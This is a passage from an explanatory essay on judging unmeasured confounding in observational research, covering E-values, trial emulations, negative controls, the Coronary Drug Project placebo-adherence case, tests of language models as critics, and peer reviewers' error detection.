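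Few people can judge whether 7.62% is a lot, so the researchers used sex for comparison. A hidden confounder three times as strongly related to income and death as sex would not have reduced the estimate to zero. This comparison is easier to debate, but choosing sex was a judgement based on subject knowledge and on how strongly sex was related to both variables. The comparison also can't show whether such a confounder exists.

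The same data gave an E-value of 1.86 from the risk ratio of 1.27, but 1.58 from the equivalent odds ratio of 1.34. Death was fairly common in this group, so the second calculation used the square root of the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio. Calculating an E-value is the easy part of a sensitivity analysis, but the result still depends on which effect measure the analyst chooses.

### False confidence and false alarm

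In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019), Ioannidis and two co-authors feared that calculating E-values automatically would give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. They also argued that a high E-value might offer little assurance, since dozens of modest confounders could add up to a very strong one.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland worried that a low E-value makes a study look worse than it is. Unmeasured confounders are often related to things the study did adjust for, such as age and sex, so adjustment has already removed some of their influence. MacLehose and colleagues called calculating E-values for unknown and unsuspected confounders "unwarranted paranoia", because epidemiology has no record of plausible findings being overturned by the discovery of such a confounder.

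Several weak confounders can together create an association that would otherwise take one strong confounder. In an invented example, a treatment has no effect, but ten independent factors each raise the risk of illness by 30%, and each is present in 55% of treated people and 45% of untreated people. Each factor alone would produce a risk ratio of about 1.03. Together they produce 1.30, which has an E-value of 1.92. A reader who looks for a single confounder of strength 1.92 will find nothing stronger than 1.3 and may conclude that the treatment has an effect.

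Together, the ten factors distort the ratio by a factor of 1.30, but another reader might overestimate this by comparing people who have all ten with people who have none. Those with all ten have 13.8 times the risk, and having all ten is 7.4 times as common among the treated as among the untreated. The bounding factor, which is the highest ratio that confounders this strong could produce, is 5.1. This reader might therefore dismiss even a result of 4, although only one treated person in 400 has all ten.

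Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, found this pattern in real records. Using data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, they compared later psychiatric diagnoses between those who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and those who had not. The records included 14 possible confounders. They assumed that there were no others, so that the fully adjusted ratio of 1.15 was the true one, and then treated some of the 14 as unmeasured.

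| | No confounders adjusted for | Five adjusted for |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the risk ratio | 7% | Under 1% |
| Lowest true ratio the bounding factor allows | 0.13 | 0.70 |

With no adjustment, the observed ratio was 1.24 and its E-value was 1.79. The 14 confounders together had real strengths of 9.93 with the exposure and 261 with the outcome, so a reader who took 1.79 as a reassuringly high bar would have badly underestimated them. But knowing those strengths would have made the study seem useless, when it was off by only 7%. The lower limit rose above 1 only after adjustment for 11 of the 14 confounders.

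The simulation is one dataset with an assumed truth, so it can't show how often this happens. But the same thing can happen in other datasets, because the formula compares the most extreme combinations of confounders, however few people have them, and those combinations get more extreme as the number of confounders grows.

VanderWeele and colleagues had already accepted in 2019 that several confounders together could easily exceed a large E-value. They answered that researchers who know of several strong confounders they can't adjust for should probably find better data, since no sensitivity analysis will make up for that much unmeasured confounding. They also argued that researchers don't need to remove confounding completely. If an estimate within 3% of the truth is good enough, researchers may only need to adjust for a cruder version of the confounders, such as income in five bands instead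 of exact income. The cruder version has less extreme levels, so its associations are smaller and easier to compare with an E-value.

Sjölander and Greenland agree that this lowers the numbers, but doubt that a working researcher could guess the strength of an imaginary, simplified version of an unmeasured confounder. Their objection seems right. The two sides disagree more about the first answer. VanderWeele and colleagues would give up on a study if its unmeasured confounders could plausibly multiply the risk by five, but Sjölander and Greenland would not, because the actual bias may still be small.

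They do agree that the E-value works best when the worry is about one known confounder that the study didn't measure. Sjölander and Greenland think such cases are very uncommon.

Critics also complain that the E-value is only the risk ratio rewritten. VanderWeele and colleagues concede that it contains no new information, but argue that the new scale helps people see differences they would otherwise overlook. For example, two studies might both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals starting at 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat the two results much alike, but the E-values for those lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49.

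### How researchers use E-values

Evidence from published studies mostly supports the fear that E-values create false confidence. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020), Blum, Tan and Ioannidis reviewed all the papers they could find up to the end of 2018 that reported E-values for their own data, a total of 87 papers with 516 E-values. Only 14 papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings, and only 19 compared their E-values with the strength of known confounders in their field.

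The size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on whether authors thought confounding was likely to matter. The median E-value was 1.82 where they thought it unlikely to matter and 1.88 where they thought it likely. An E-value of 1.82 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.25, or 0.80 for a protective exposure. VanderWeele and Ding had used a risk ratio of 0.80, for breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, as their example of comparatively weak evidence.

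VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, replied that papers without E-values did worse at discussing unmeasured confounding, since 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals didn't comment on it at all. They also noted that the median E-value for the confidence interval did differ in the expected direction, at 1.49 where authors dismissed confounding and 1.28 where they didn't. But 33 of the 87 papers with E-values gave none for the interval, and only 34 named a specific confounder they had not accounted for. VanderWeele and Mathur suspected that researchers were more likely to report E-values when they were large. They proposed that authors always give the interval's E-value, name the likely confounders, and compare the E-value with associations from earlier studies or from their own covariates.

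Some papers misdescribe E-values. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* calls them "expected values" and cites 1.25 as the usual threshold for a potentially causal effect. Any risk ratio above about 1.04 would meet that threshold. VanderWeele and Ding had explicitly declined to set one.

### Four language models do a sensitivity analysis

If researchers often calculate the E-value without thinking about what it means, a language model might help with either step. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (March 2026), Xiang, Zhang and Feng tested ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four published studies that had reported a total of 11 E-values. The studies covered smoking and pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring), weight loss and back pain, drugs and survival in Alzheimer's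 disease, and PCBs (industrial pollutants) and high blood pressure.

Each model received a summary of the study with its exposure, outcome, measured confounders and effect size, but not the E-value formula. It had to calculate the E-value, judge how likely unmeasured confounding was to explain the result ("unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely"), and name three unmeasured confounders.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got all 11 E-values right. DeepSeek's errors ranged from −0.01 to 0.23. The arithmetic was fairly easy, since all 11 published values come from putting the effect size, or its inverse, into the basic formula. The models did have to invert the effect size in the right cases. The paper's printed formula omits that step, so it would give an E-value of 1.18 for the back pain study's ratio of 0.94, instead of the correct 1.32.

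The second task is harder to score. DeepSeek answered "possibly" all 11 times. The other three models' verdicts broadly followed the E-value, which Xiang and colleagues treat as a strength. But a rule based on the E-value alone, with two cut-offs ("highly likely" below 1.4 and "unlikely" above 3), would reproduce all of Claude's verdicts. Good judgement should sometimes depart from the E-value, for the reasons VanderWeele gives about context. ChatGPT did so once, answering "possibly" for an E-value of 1.32 in the back pain study and "highly likely" for 1.321 in the Alzheimer's study. That might reflect the different covariates, or it might be noise.

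There was also no reliable right answer to compare the chatbots' answers with. The smoking study's published conclusion was that confounding was not a very plausible explanation for any of its three results, whose E-values were 3.69, 2.02 and 1.83. ChatGPT and Claude agreed about the first and answered "possibly" for the other two. Xiang and colleagues treat this as an improvement on the published conclusion, and it may well be, but nobody knows how the missing confounders affected the results.

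In the third task, the models' suggestions only had to be plausible, and Xiang and colleagues judged that all four models passed. Some of the suggestions are good. All four models named exposure to dust and similar hazards at work as a confounder of smoking and lung scarring, and Xiang and colleagues cite research linking work to both smoking and scarring. Claude suggested how often people eat fish and where the fish comes from as a confounder of PCBs and blood pressure, which makes sense because fish can carry PCBs and diet affects blood pressure.

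Other suggestions seem weaker, because a confounder must affect both the exposure and the outcome. Gemini named adherence to treatment in the Alzheimer's study, but patients can only adhere to a drug after a doctor prescribes it, so adherence can't be a common cause of treatment and survival. DeepSeek named second-hand smoke in the smoking study, but living with a smoker was already one of the three exposures. Gemini also named genetic predisposition to high blood pressure, which clearly affects the outcome, but it isn't obvious why it would affect the amount of PCBs in someone's blood.

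None of the prompts included a question about how strong the named confounders were, which a critic needs to know to interpret an E-value. For example, the E-value for ever having smoked was 3.69. To judge whether dust at work could explain that result, a critic needs to know how much more common dusty jobs are among smokers and how much dust raises the risk of lung scarring. Both figures must be adjusted for age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation and population density, because the study already adjusted for them, and deprivation probably accounts for some of the link between manual work and smoking. The critic also has to consider how much dust, genes and past infections could explain together. The best source for these associations is earlier studies that measured them, but VanderWeele and Mathur warn that such associations vary between populations and with the covariates each study adjusted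 for.

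## How can a charge of confounding be checked?

The language models can't be marked right or wrong for naming dust at work as a confounder in the study of smoking and lung scarring, because nobody knows how much it distorted the result. To score a critic, testers need another source for the right answer. They can compare the study with a randomised trial, look for an effect where none is possible, ask experts to agree on a list of confounders, simulate data with a known confounder, or plant a flaw in a paper.

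### Randomised trials of the same question

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested how often careful observational studies agree with randomized trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the project used American insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials, two of them still running. Each imitation compared people who had just started one drug with people who had just started another, and used propensity scores to match them on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment. The team registered every protocol before looking at the results.

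| | All 32 trials | 16 closest imitations | 16 looser imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Full or partial agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

This is close to a best case, because the team chose trials whose main confounders appear in insurance records. The team also classified the imitations as close or loose after the fact.

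Adjustment clearly removed a lot of confounding in some of these studies. For LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio from the records was 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after it, against 0.87 in the trial. In three other diabetes studies, the comparison drugs were much cheaper, and the researchers expected some confounding by social position to remain. All three studies made the drug look better than the trial did, as one would expect if better-off patients got the expensive drug. But only the gap for SAVOR-TIMI, 0.81 against 1.00 in the trial, was too large to explain by chance.

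Other disagreements between trials and records probably have little to do with confounding. IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, found a ratio of 0.85, while the records gave 1.13. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual maintenance drugs on the day of randomisation, which can make them worse for a while. Ordinary patients seldom do this, so the trial and the records measured somewhat different effects.

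Heyard, Held and colleagues (*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, 2023) looked for such differences across 29 of the pairs. Three differences explained nearly all the disagreement beyond chance: stopping maintenance drugs at randomisation, starting treatment in hospital (where insurance records don't show drug use), and drug effects that take a long time to appear. Some of that fit may be luck, since they searched 1,024 models for 29 data points.

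Results also differ between trials. Two trials of the blood thinner rivaroxaban had almost identical designs, but one found a ratio of 0.68 in patients with clots in the deep veins, and the other found 1.12 in patients with clots in the lungs. The insurance records gave 0.75 and 0.67, respectively. The same method therefore appears to reproduce one trial's result but not the other's, although the difference between the trials could be due to chance.

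Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement in a broader comparison, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, which covered 106 pairs of observational and trial estimates from 49 studies. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.58, or 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the observational study imitated the trial more closely. On average, the observational estimates were close to the trial results, with a ratio of 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), but in 17% of pairs the two differed by a factor of more than about 1.4.

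Even these results may overstate how well observational studies match trials. In nearly all cases the researchers already knew the trial's result, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, so some failed attempts to imitate a trial may never have been published. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review, by Hemkens and colleagues, of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Across 16 comparisons, those studies overestimated the treatments' effect on mortality by a factor of 1.31.

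A trial can therefore show that an observational estimate was probably wrong for the people in the trial. It measures the total error, which may combine confounding, other biases, chance and a difference between the questions studied, so it doesn't identify the variable responsible. If a critic blames income and a trial later contradicts the study, as happened with hormone therapy, the critic may still have been wrong about income. Agreement doesn't prove that a study was free of error either, since two errors can cancel out.

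### Negative controls

A negative control is an exposure that can't affect the outcome being studied, or an outcome that the exposure can't affect, so any association must come from bias or chance. A Danish study of 848,786 pregnancies found more of certain birth defects among women who took SSRI antidepressants. Catalog of Bias reports that the risk was similar among women who had stopped taking the drugs and were off them during pregnancy. Their babies had not been exposed, so the excess probably came from something else about women who use antidepressants.

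A negative control only works if it shares the confounders of the association under study. Road accidents would be a poor control for a study of cholesterol and heart disease if diet were the suspected confounder, because diet has little to do with road accidents. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can test this assumption fully. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the assumption was reasonable.

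A control can also fail for reasons other than confounding. For example, people on a drug may see doctors more often and so be diagnosed with more conditions of every kind, which is called detection bias. As *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* notes, negative controls generally can't tell one kind of bias from another. A control that shows no association may have too few cases to reveal one, or two biases may offset each other.

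RCT-DUPLICATE gives some idea of how well controls work in practice. It checked 35 control outcomes, some with no expected effect and some with a known one, and 83% came out as expected. But of the six studies where a control failed, five still agreed well with their trials. The IMPACT study passed its control test, on pneumonia, yet disagreed with its trial more than any other study did.

### The men who took their placebo

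A well-known negative control comes from within a randomised trial, the Coronary Drug Project. Between 1966 and 1969, the trial enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and gave about 2,800 of them a placebo. One of the drugs it tested, clofibrate, did not help. Within five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to placebo.

In 1980 the investigators compared men who had taken at least 80% of their pills with men who had taken fewer. Those who had taken at least 80% died at a lower rate whether they had been assigned to clofibrate or to placebo. In the clofibrate group, 15.0% of them died, compared with 24.6% of the others, which by itself would suggest that the drug saves lives. In the placebo group, 15.1% of the 1,813 men who had taken at least 80% died, compared with 28.2% of the 882 others, a gap of 13.1 percentage points.

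A placebo has no active ingredient, so taking it should have almost no effect on whether a man dies. Expecting to get better might change the pain he reports, but it is much less likely to prevent a fatal heart attack. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, acknowledge that their reading of the case depends on this assumption. A study cited in *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* gives some outside support to the idea that people who take their pills differ in other ways. It linked better adherence to fewer road and workplace accidents.

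The 1980 investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, including age, smoking, blood pressure and earlier heart attacks, but the gap only fell to 9.4 points. They concluded that the two groups differed in ways the data didn't capture. Many trial researchers took the result as proof that no analysis could correct for the differences between patients who take their pills and those who don't.

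In *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2016) reanalyzed the trial's data. The official tapes had become corrupted, but the trial's chief statistician had kept a copy. They first repeated the 1980 analysis and got slightly different results because they had to rebuild some variables and correct errors. They then made two main changes to the analysis.

One change was to drop the 1980 analysis's assumption that a man who missed a visit had taken no pills. Men who missed a visit had 1.8 times the death rate of those who attended, so the assumption put men at higher risk of death in the group counted as not taking pills. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's last known pill-taking, and stopped following him in the analysis at his third missed visit in a row.

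The other change was to adjust for health during the trial. Men who developed angina or heart failure were more likely to stop taking their pills, and also more likely to die. The trial had recorded these illnesses, but in 1980 there was no suitable method of adjusting for them. Murray and Hernán used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to men whose pill-taking was unusual for someone with their medical history. If only half the men with worsening angina keep taking their pills, each man who continues counts twice, once for himself and once for a similar man who stopped. With a real drug, health during the trial could be both a mediator and a confounder, and this method can adjust for it without removing part of the drug's effect.

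| Gap in five-year deaths (percentage points) | No adjustment | Adjusted for health at the start | Also adjusted for health during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis, 1980 | 13.1 | 9.4 | Not possible then |
| Repeat of the 1980 analysis | 14.3 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| New rule for missed visits | 11.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The final gap of 2.5 points has an interval of −2.1 to 7.0, so there may be no gap. Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from factors the trial had measured. A critic in 1980 who blamed an unrecorded trait, such as conscientiousness, would have sounded convincing but probably been mostly wrong. An unmeasured confounder could still account for a few points.

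How missed visits were handled mattered as much as the new method. With the 1980 rule for missed visits, even modern adjustment left a gap of 7.6 points (2.0 to 13.1). Part of what had looked like unmeasured confounding was apparently a mistake about who was taking pills. Six other ways of handling missed visits gave gaps between 0.2 and 3.6 points, so the result doesn't depend on one choice.

Murray and Hernán's later re-analysis used a better measure of pill-taking over time and found gaps from −0.7 to 4.5 points. The intervals were very wide (−6.3 to 15.3 for the largest gap), and even the unadjusted gaps in these models were compatible with zero, so the re-analysis is weaker evidence than these estimates alone suggest.

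Everyone who worked on these data knew the answer should be about zero. If the pills had contained a new drug, one team might have reported 9.4 points and another 2.5, and no one could have told from the data alone which was closer to the truth.

### Lists, simulations and planted flaws

Another kind of right answer from the same trial is a list of confounders chosen by experts. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) combined the variables used in 1980, those added in 2016, and those that a group of experts added or removed in 2024. For contrast, they included 60 variables from the trial that no study had chosen, such as administrative records and expected side effects of the drugs. A critic should identify only the first group as confounders.

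Such a list is easy to score against, and it tests whether a critic can name specific variables. But it only measures agreement with the experts, whose views changed between 1980 and 2024. The 1980 team chose variables that were known or suspected causes of heart attacks, without requiring that they affect pill-taking. A real confounder might also be missing from the list because nobody thought of it. And a list that says only "angina" can leave out when it was recorded, which matters because the new analysis made progress by using angina recorded during the trial as well as at the start.

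A tester who simulates data writes the rules that generate it, and so knows the right answer. The invented table of hormone users near the start is a small simulation, built so that the true ratio is 1. A tester can make the hidden confounder stronger or weaker and see at what strength a critic notices it. But the critic can only find confounders that the tester thought to include. If the variables have names like X and Z, the test also doesn't draw on the knowledge of medicine and human behaviour that real criticism needs.

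Researchers can make simulations more realistic by building a known effect into real records. Bots and colleagues describe a method that starts with an outcome the drug being studied can't affect. It then adds enough artificial cases to double the outcome's frequency, which makes the true ratio 2. The method uses a statistical model to assign the extra cases, so they can only reflect characteristics in the records. Any unrecorded confounder would probably have less influence on the artificial cases than on the real ones.

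Testers can evaluate a critic on a whole paper by planting a flaw in it. They might take a sound study of coffee and lung cancer, delete smoking from the list of variables it adjusts for, and see whether the critic objects. This gives a clear measure of recall for that kind of flaw. Precision is harder to measure, because the original paper may have flaws of its own. If the critic also objects to how the study measured coffee drinking, the testers can't count that as a false alarm without asking an expert. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, especially if the edit leaves the methods section inconsistent with the results.

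### "Social position may confound this"

A critic that names social position as a confounder in every observational study will seldom be wrong, because social position affects so many habits and illnesses. But this charge doesn't help a reader tell a sound study from a badly confounded one, and neither does the remark that unmeasured confounding may remain.

In *How Should We Critique Research?*, Gwern argues that any study can be criticized in so many ways that most criticisms mean little, and that a good one has a chance of changing what someone does. In *Beyond Standard Errors, Part I*, Hainmueller suggests replacing the usual statement that hidden bias "may be a problem" with a statement of how large the bias would have to be to be one.

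For the placebo gap, a useful criticism in 1980 could have gone like this:

- The analysis leaves out heart failure that begins or worsens during the trial.
- Men with worsening heart failure are less likely to keep taking up to nine pills a day.
- They are also more likely to die, whatever they take.
- This makes the placebo look protective. If 30% of the men who took few pills had worsening heart failure, compared with 10% of the faithful takers, and it raised the risk of death by 30 points, it would account for 6 of the 13.1 points (0.20 × 30).
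- The trial recorded heart failure at follow-up visits. If adjusting for it properly barely changes the gap, the criticism is wrong or unimportant.

The percentages are invented, but a critic could look for real ones. The re-analysis later ran roughly this check, but it adjusted for many illnesses together, so it can't show how much heart failure contributed.

Stating the direction of the alleged bias matters because some criticisms, if true, support the claim they are meant to weaken. If a drug's users die less often and a critic objects that doctors gave it to the sickest patients, the objection implies that the drug works even better than the study found. Rosenbaum (2015), in *Some Counterclaims Undermine Themselves in Observational Studies*, shows that supposing even that bias produced the whole association can sometimes strengthen the evidence for an effect.

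Demanding all of this from every critic may be too strict. In a 1960 article, the biostatistician Irwin Bross urged critics to avoid hit-and-run attacks and speculation. Gelman (2017) replies in *Learning from and responding to statistical criticism* that nearly all criticism has value, and that flawed criticism has improved his own papers. He notes that journals let reviewers raise a possible problem without proving that it matters, and leave the author to deal with it.

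That seems reasonable when a reviewer raises three or four points, but a language model can easily generate fifty, and someone still has to read them.

### When few claims are badly confounded

Suppose 100 of 1,000 published claims are badly confounded and the other 900 are sound enough to rely on. Three hypothetical critics each read all the claims and flag the ones they consider badly confounded.

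| Critic | Bad claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |
| Eager | 90 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 17% |
| Selective | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 57% |

The eager critic has a recall of 90%, but five out of six of its warnings are false alarms. Some real models have come close to flagging everything. Huntington-Klein and Murray tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview in late 2024, and both labelled about nine variables in ten as confounders under one form of question.

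In general, if a share p of claims are bad, and the critic flags a share r of the bad ones (its recall) and a share f of the sound ones, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Precision therefore depends on the mix of claims as well as on the critic. If half the claims in a test were bad, the same eager critic would have a precision of 64%. A benchmark with many flawed papers can make a critic look far more trustworthy than it would be in ordinary use. Nobody knows the value of p for published research. The 17% of pairs that differed substantially in the 2026 comparison can't be used as an estimate, because those studies were unusually careful and many of the differences had other causes.

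The eager critic may be more useful than the selective one if its warnings are easy to check. It finds 30 more bad claims but also raises 405 more false alarms, or 13.5 for each extra bad claim. That many false alarms may be acceptable if checking a warning means rerunning an analysis with one more recorded variable, but not if each check needs a new study to measure something nobody recorded.

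## How often do human authors and reviewers catch confounding?

The usefulness of a model's warnings depends partly on how well people catch confounders without them. A study's authors should have the best chance, since they know how they recruited people and what they failed to record. Reviewers get the next chance, before publication.

### What authors write about confounding

*Interpretation of epidemiologic studies very often lacked adequate consideration of confounding* (Hemkens, Ewald and colleagues, 2017) examined a random sample of 120 observational studies published in leading medical and epidemiological journals in 2011 and 2012. The reviewers read the abstracts and discussion sections to see whether each study's authors considered confounding when interpreting their results. *Evaluation of confounding in epidemiologic studies assessing alcohol consumption* (Wallach, Serghiou and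 colleagues, 2020) applied the same questions to 87 studies of alcohol and ischaemic heart disease, which is caused by poor blood supply to the heart.

| What the authors wrote | 120 studies from leading journals | 87 alcohol studies |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned confounding by name | 68 (57%) | 56 (64%) |
| Only alluded to it | 20 (17%) | 18 (21%) |
| Did neither | 32 (27%) | 13 (15%) |
| Named a specific confounder they had not adjusted for | 34 (28%) | 26 (30%) |
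| Said confounding possibly or probably affected the main findings | 29 (24%) | 29 (33%) |
| Urged caution because of confounding | 2 (2%) | 5 (6%) |
| Included a limitation about confounding or other bias in their conclusions | 4 (3%) | 9 (10%) |

In both samples, far more authors acknowledged that confounding might have affected their findings than told readers to be careful. Of the 87 alcohol papers, only one said confounding had probably affected its main result, while 28 called this possible, 15 called it unlikely, and 43 gave no view.

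Hemkens and colleagues found no sign that admitting a weakness hurts a paper, though authors may fear it does. Papers whose authors called confounding possible or likely had a median of 6.3 citations a year, compared with 4.0 for papers whose authors called it unlikely. This comparison is itself observational, and strong research groups might be both more open about confounding and more often cited.

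These reviews measure what authors wrote about confounding, which can differ from what they noticed. An author who adjusts for smoking because it is a confounder has caught it, even if the discussion section never uses the word. Some of the authors who called confounding unlikely may also have been right. Nobody knows which of these 207 studies were badly confounded, so neither review can measure recall, the share of badly confounded studies whose authors caught the problem. The reviews do show that readers can't rely on authors to warn them about confounding.

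Authors may be acknowledging confounding more often. Of the 13 most recent alcohol studies, from 2010 onwards, 12 mentioned confounding by name, though only two included a call for caution.

### Eighty-five studies and no two alike

The variables authors adjust for are better evidence of what they think the confounders are. Wallach and colleagues could list the variables in the largest statistical model for 85 of the alcohol studies, and the median was nine per study. They grouped the 760 variables into 88 broad types. Smoking appeared in 93% of the models, age in 87%, body size in 67%, physical activity in 47% and education in 46%. Thirty-three types appeared in only one study each, and no two studies adjusted for the same combination.

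Even studies that included the same variable often measured it differently. Of the 68 that categorized smoking, only 20 simply used never, former and current smokers. Broad categories can leave some confounding, because "current smoker" includes people who smoke two cigarettes a day and people who smoke forty.

Only three of the models included drinking history. Leaving it out looks like a serious mistake, because some people stop drinking when they become ill. If a study counts them as non-drinkers, moderate drinkers will look healthier by comparison even if alcohol does nothing for the heart.

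Not all of this variety is error. One causal diagram can have several valid adjustment sets, a study of men has no need to adjust for sex, and authors can adjust only for variables that were recorded. Wallach and colleagues think the variety more likely reflects a lack of consensus about what to adjust for, but their data can't distinguish that from these legitimate reasons.

Some of the adjustments look doubtful. Of the 34 studies with only male participants, 16 adjusted for cholesterol or its treatment and 12 for systolic blood pressure. Alcohol affects both cholesterol and blood pressure, so they could be mediators instead of confounders.

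Researchers often don't use a causal argument to choose which variables to adjust for. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reviewed 66 observational papers on risk factors, published in 2020 and 2021 in the Lancet, the BMJ, JAMA or their sister journals. Fifty-eight tried to explain an outcome rather than just predict it. The most common approach among these was to adjust for a list of variables fixed in advance, for reasons that varied from paper to paper. Thirteen used stepwise selection, in which software adds or drops variables according to how well the model fits. Others kept whichever variables had a statistically significant association when tested one at a time. Only three of the 58 showed a causal diagram.

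Neither automatic method can tell a confounder from a mediator, but the resulting estimates aren't always bad. Reinhammar and Waernbaum simulated a study of smoking and severe Covid-19 among people with multiple sclerosis, in which the true odds ratio was 1.225 and the correct adjustment set was age and sex. In the simplest version, the unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.54 on average. Stepwise selection cut the error to 0.10, and adjusting for age and sex by a suitable method cut it to 0.01. So a poor rule removed most of the confounding, but the task was easy because the data included both confounders, and no selection rule can pick a variable that wasn't measured.

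The sample probably overstates how common these habits are in observational research generally, because the search terms were "risk factor" and "regression". One author did all the classifying.

### Three errors out of nine

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest test of reviewers, which involved 607 reviewers at the BMJ. The researchers disguised three published papers and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. On average, the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, a recall of 29% to 33%.

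Reviewers varied a lot in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about failures of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. On the first paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, so finding either one error or four was fairly ordinary.

Two earlier experiments gave similar results. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the BMJ inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish, and 221 reviewers returned reports. The median reviewer found two, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues described sending reviewers at an emergency medicine journal a made-up trial of a migraine treatment that contained ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and two thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the paper's conclusions.

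Journals usually ask more than one person. If each of several independent reviewers finds a share r of the errors on average, the share that at least one of n reviewers finds is no more than

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently caught 29% of errors, two reviewers would together catch about 50% and three about 64%. The real figures would be lower, because some errors are easier to catch than others, so reviewers would tend to find the same ones.

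### Can training help?

The BMJ experiment mainly tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) randomly divided the reviewers into three groups. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and the third received nothing.

| Average major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-taught |
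|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Trained reviewers caught about one more error than untrained reviewers on the second paper. On the third paper, the differences were smaller and were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well each reviewer had done at the start.

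Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper (92% of the self-taught and 84% of the workshop group, against 76% of the untrained). But all three papers should have been rejected, so the experiment can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones or only made them harsher. It also provides little evidence about precision.

Other evidence on training is also discouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the trials differed considerably. Choosing different reviewers may work better. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, a randomised trial, found that adding a statistical reviewer improved reporting. Better reporting makes a confounder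 easier to spot, but a clearly reported comparison can still be badly confounded.

### Did the reviewers see more than they reported?

A recall of 30% may understate how many errors the reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, who had reviewed a paper in one of the BMJ's experiments, wrote to Times Higher Education that she had seen many errors, listed three fatal ones and offered to provide more, but the journal never asked. She was sure that many other reviewers would have done the same. Richard Smith, who edited the BMJ at the time and co-wrote the training trial, replied there that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong.

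In the trial's report, Schroter and colleagues partly support her, acknowledging that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. But that can't explain the errors missed by reviewers who didn't recommend rejection. Nearly a quarter of the untrained group did not recommend rejecting the second paper, and across all three papers, reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

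There is also reason to think 30% is too high. Fewer than half of the invited reviewers agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the later averages come from the better reviewers.

### From randomised trials to confounding

The BMJ's three test papers all described randomised trials of different ways of organising clinical work, and the migraine paper was also a randomised trial. Schroter and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other kinds of study. This is a large gap for confounding, because the reviewer of a properly randomised trial doesn't need to work out why some people got the treatment and others didn't.

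The planted error closest to confounding was biased randomisation, which lets the groups differ from the start. Reviewers found it more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. This result alone might suggest that reviewers are better at catching confounding than most other errors.

But reviewers of trials routinely check the randomisation, and the methods section contains the evidence they need. A confounder that the authors never considered may not appear anywhere in the paper, so the reviewer has to supply it from knowledge of the subject. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, which may be more comparable to a missing confounder. On the other hand, confounding is the best-known weakness of observational research, so reviewers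 presumably look for it. Recall for a missing confounder could be above or below 30%.

*Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ* offers a small piece of evidence for pessimism about reviewers. Arthur read the published reviews of 12 BMJ articles from July 2021 and scored them out of five. The median was 4.5 for handling errors within the study, but only 2 for questioning the beliefs behind it, such as how a treatment is supposed to work. Finding confounders requires questioning those beliefs. However, the ratings cover only 12 articles and come from one person using his own criteria, with no list of planted errors to check the reviews against.

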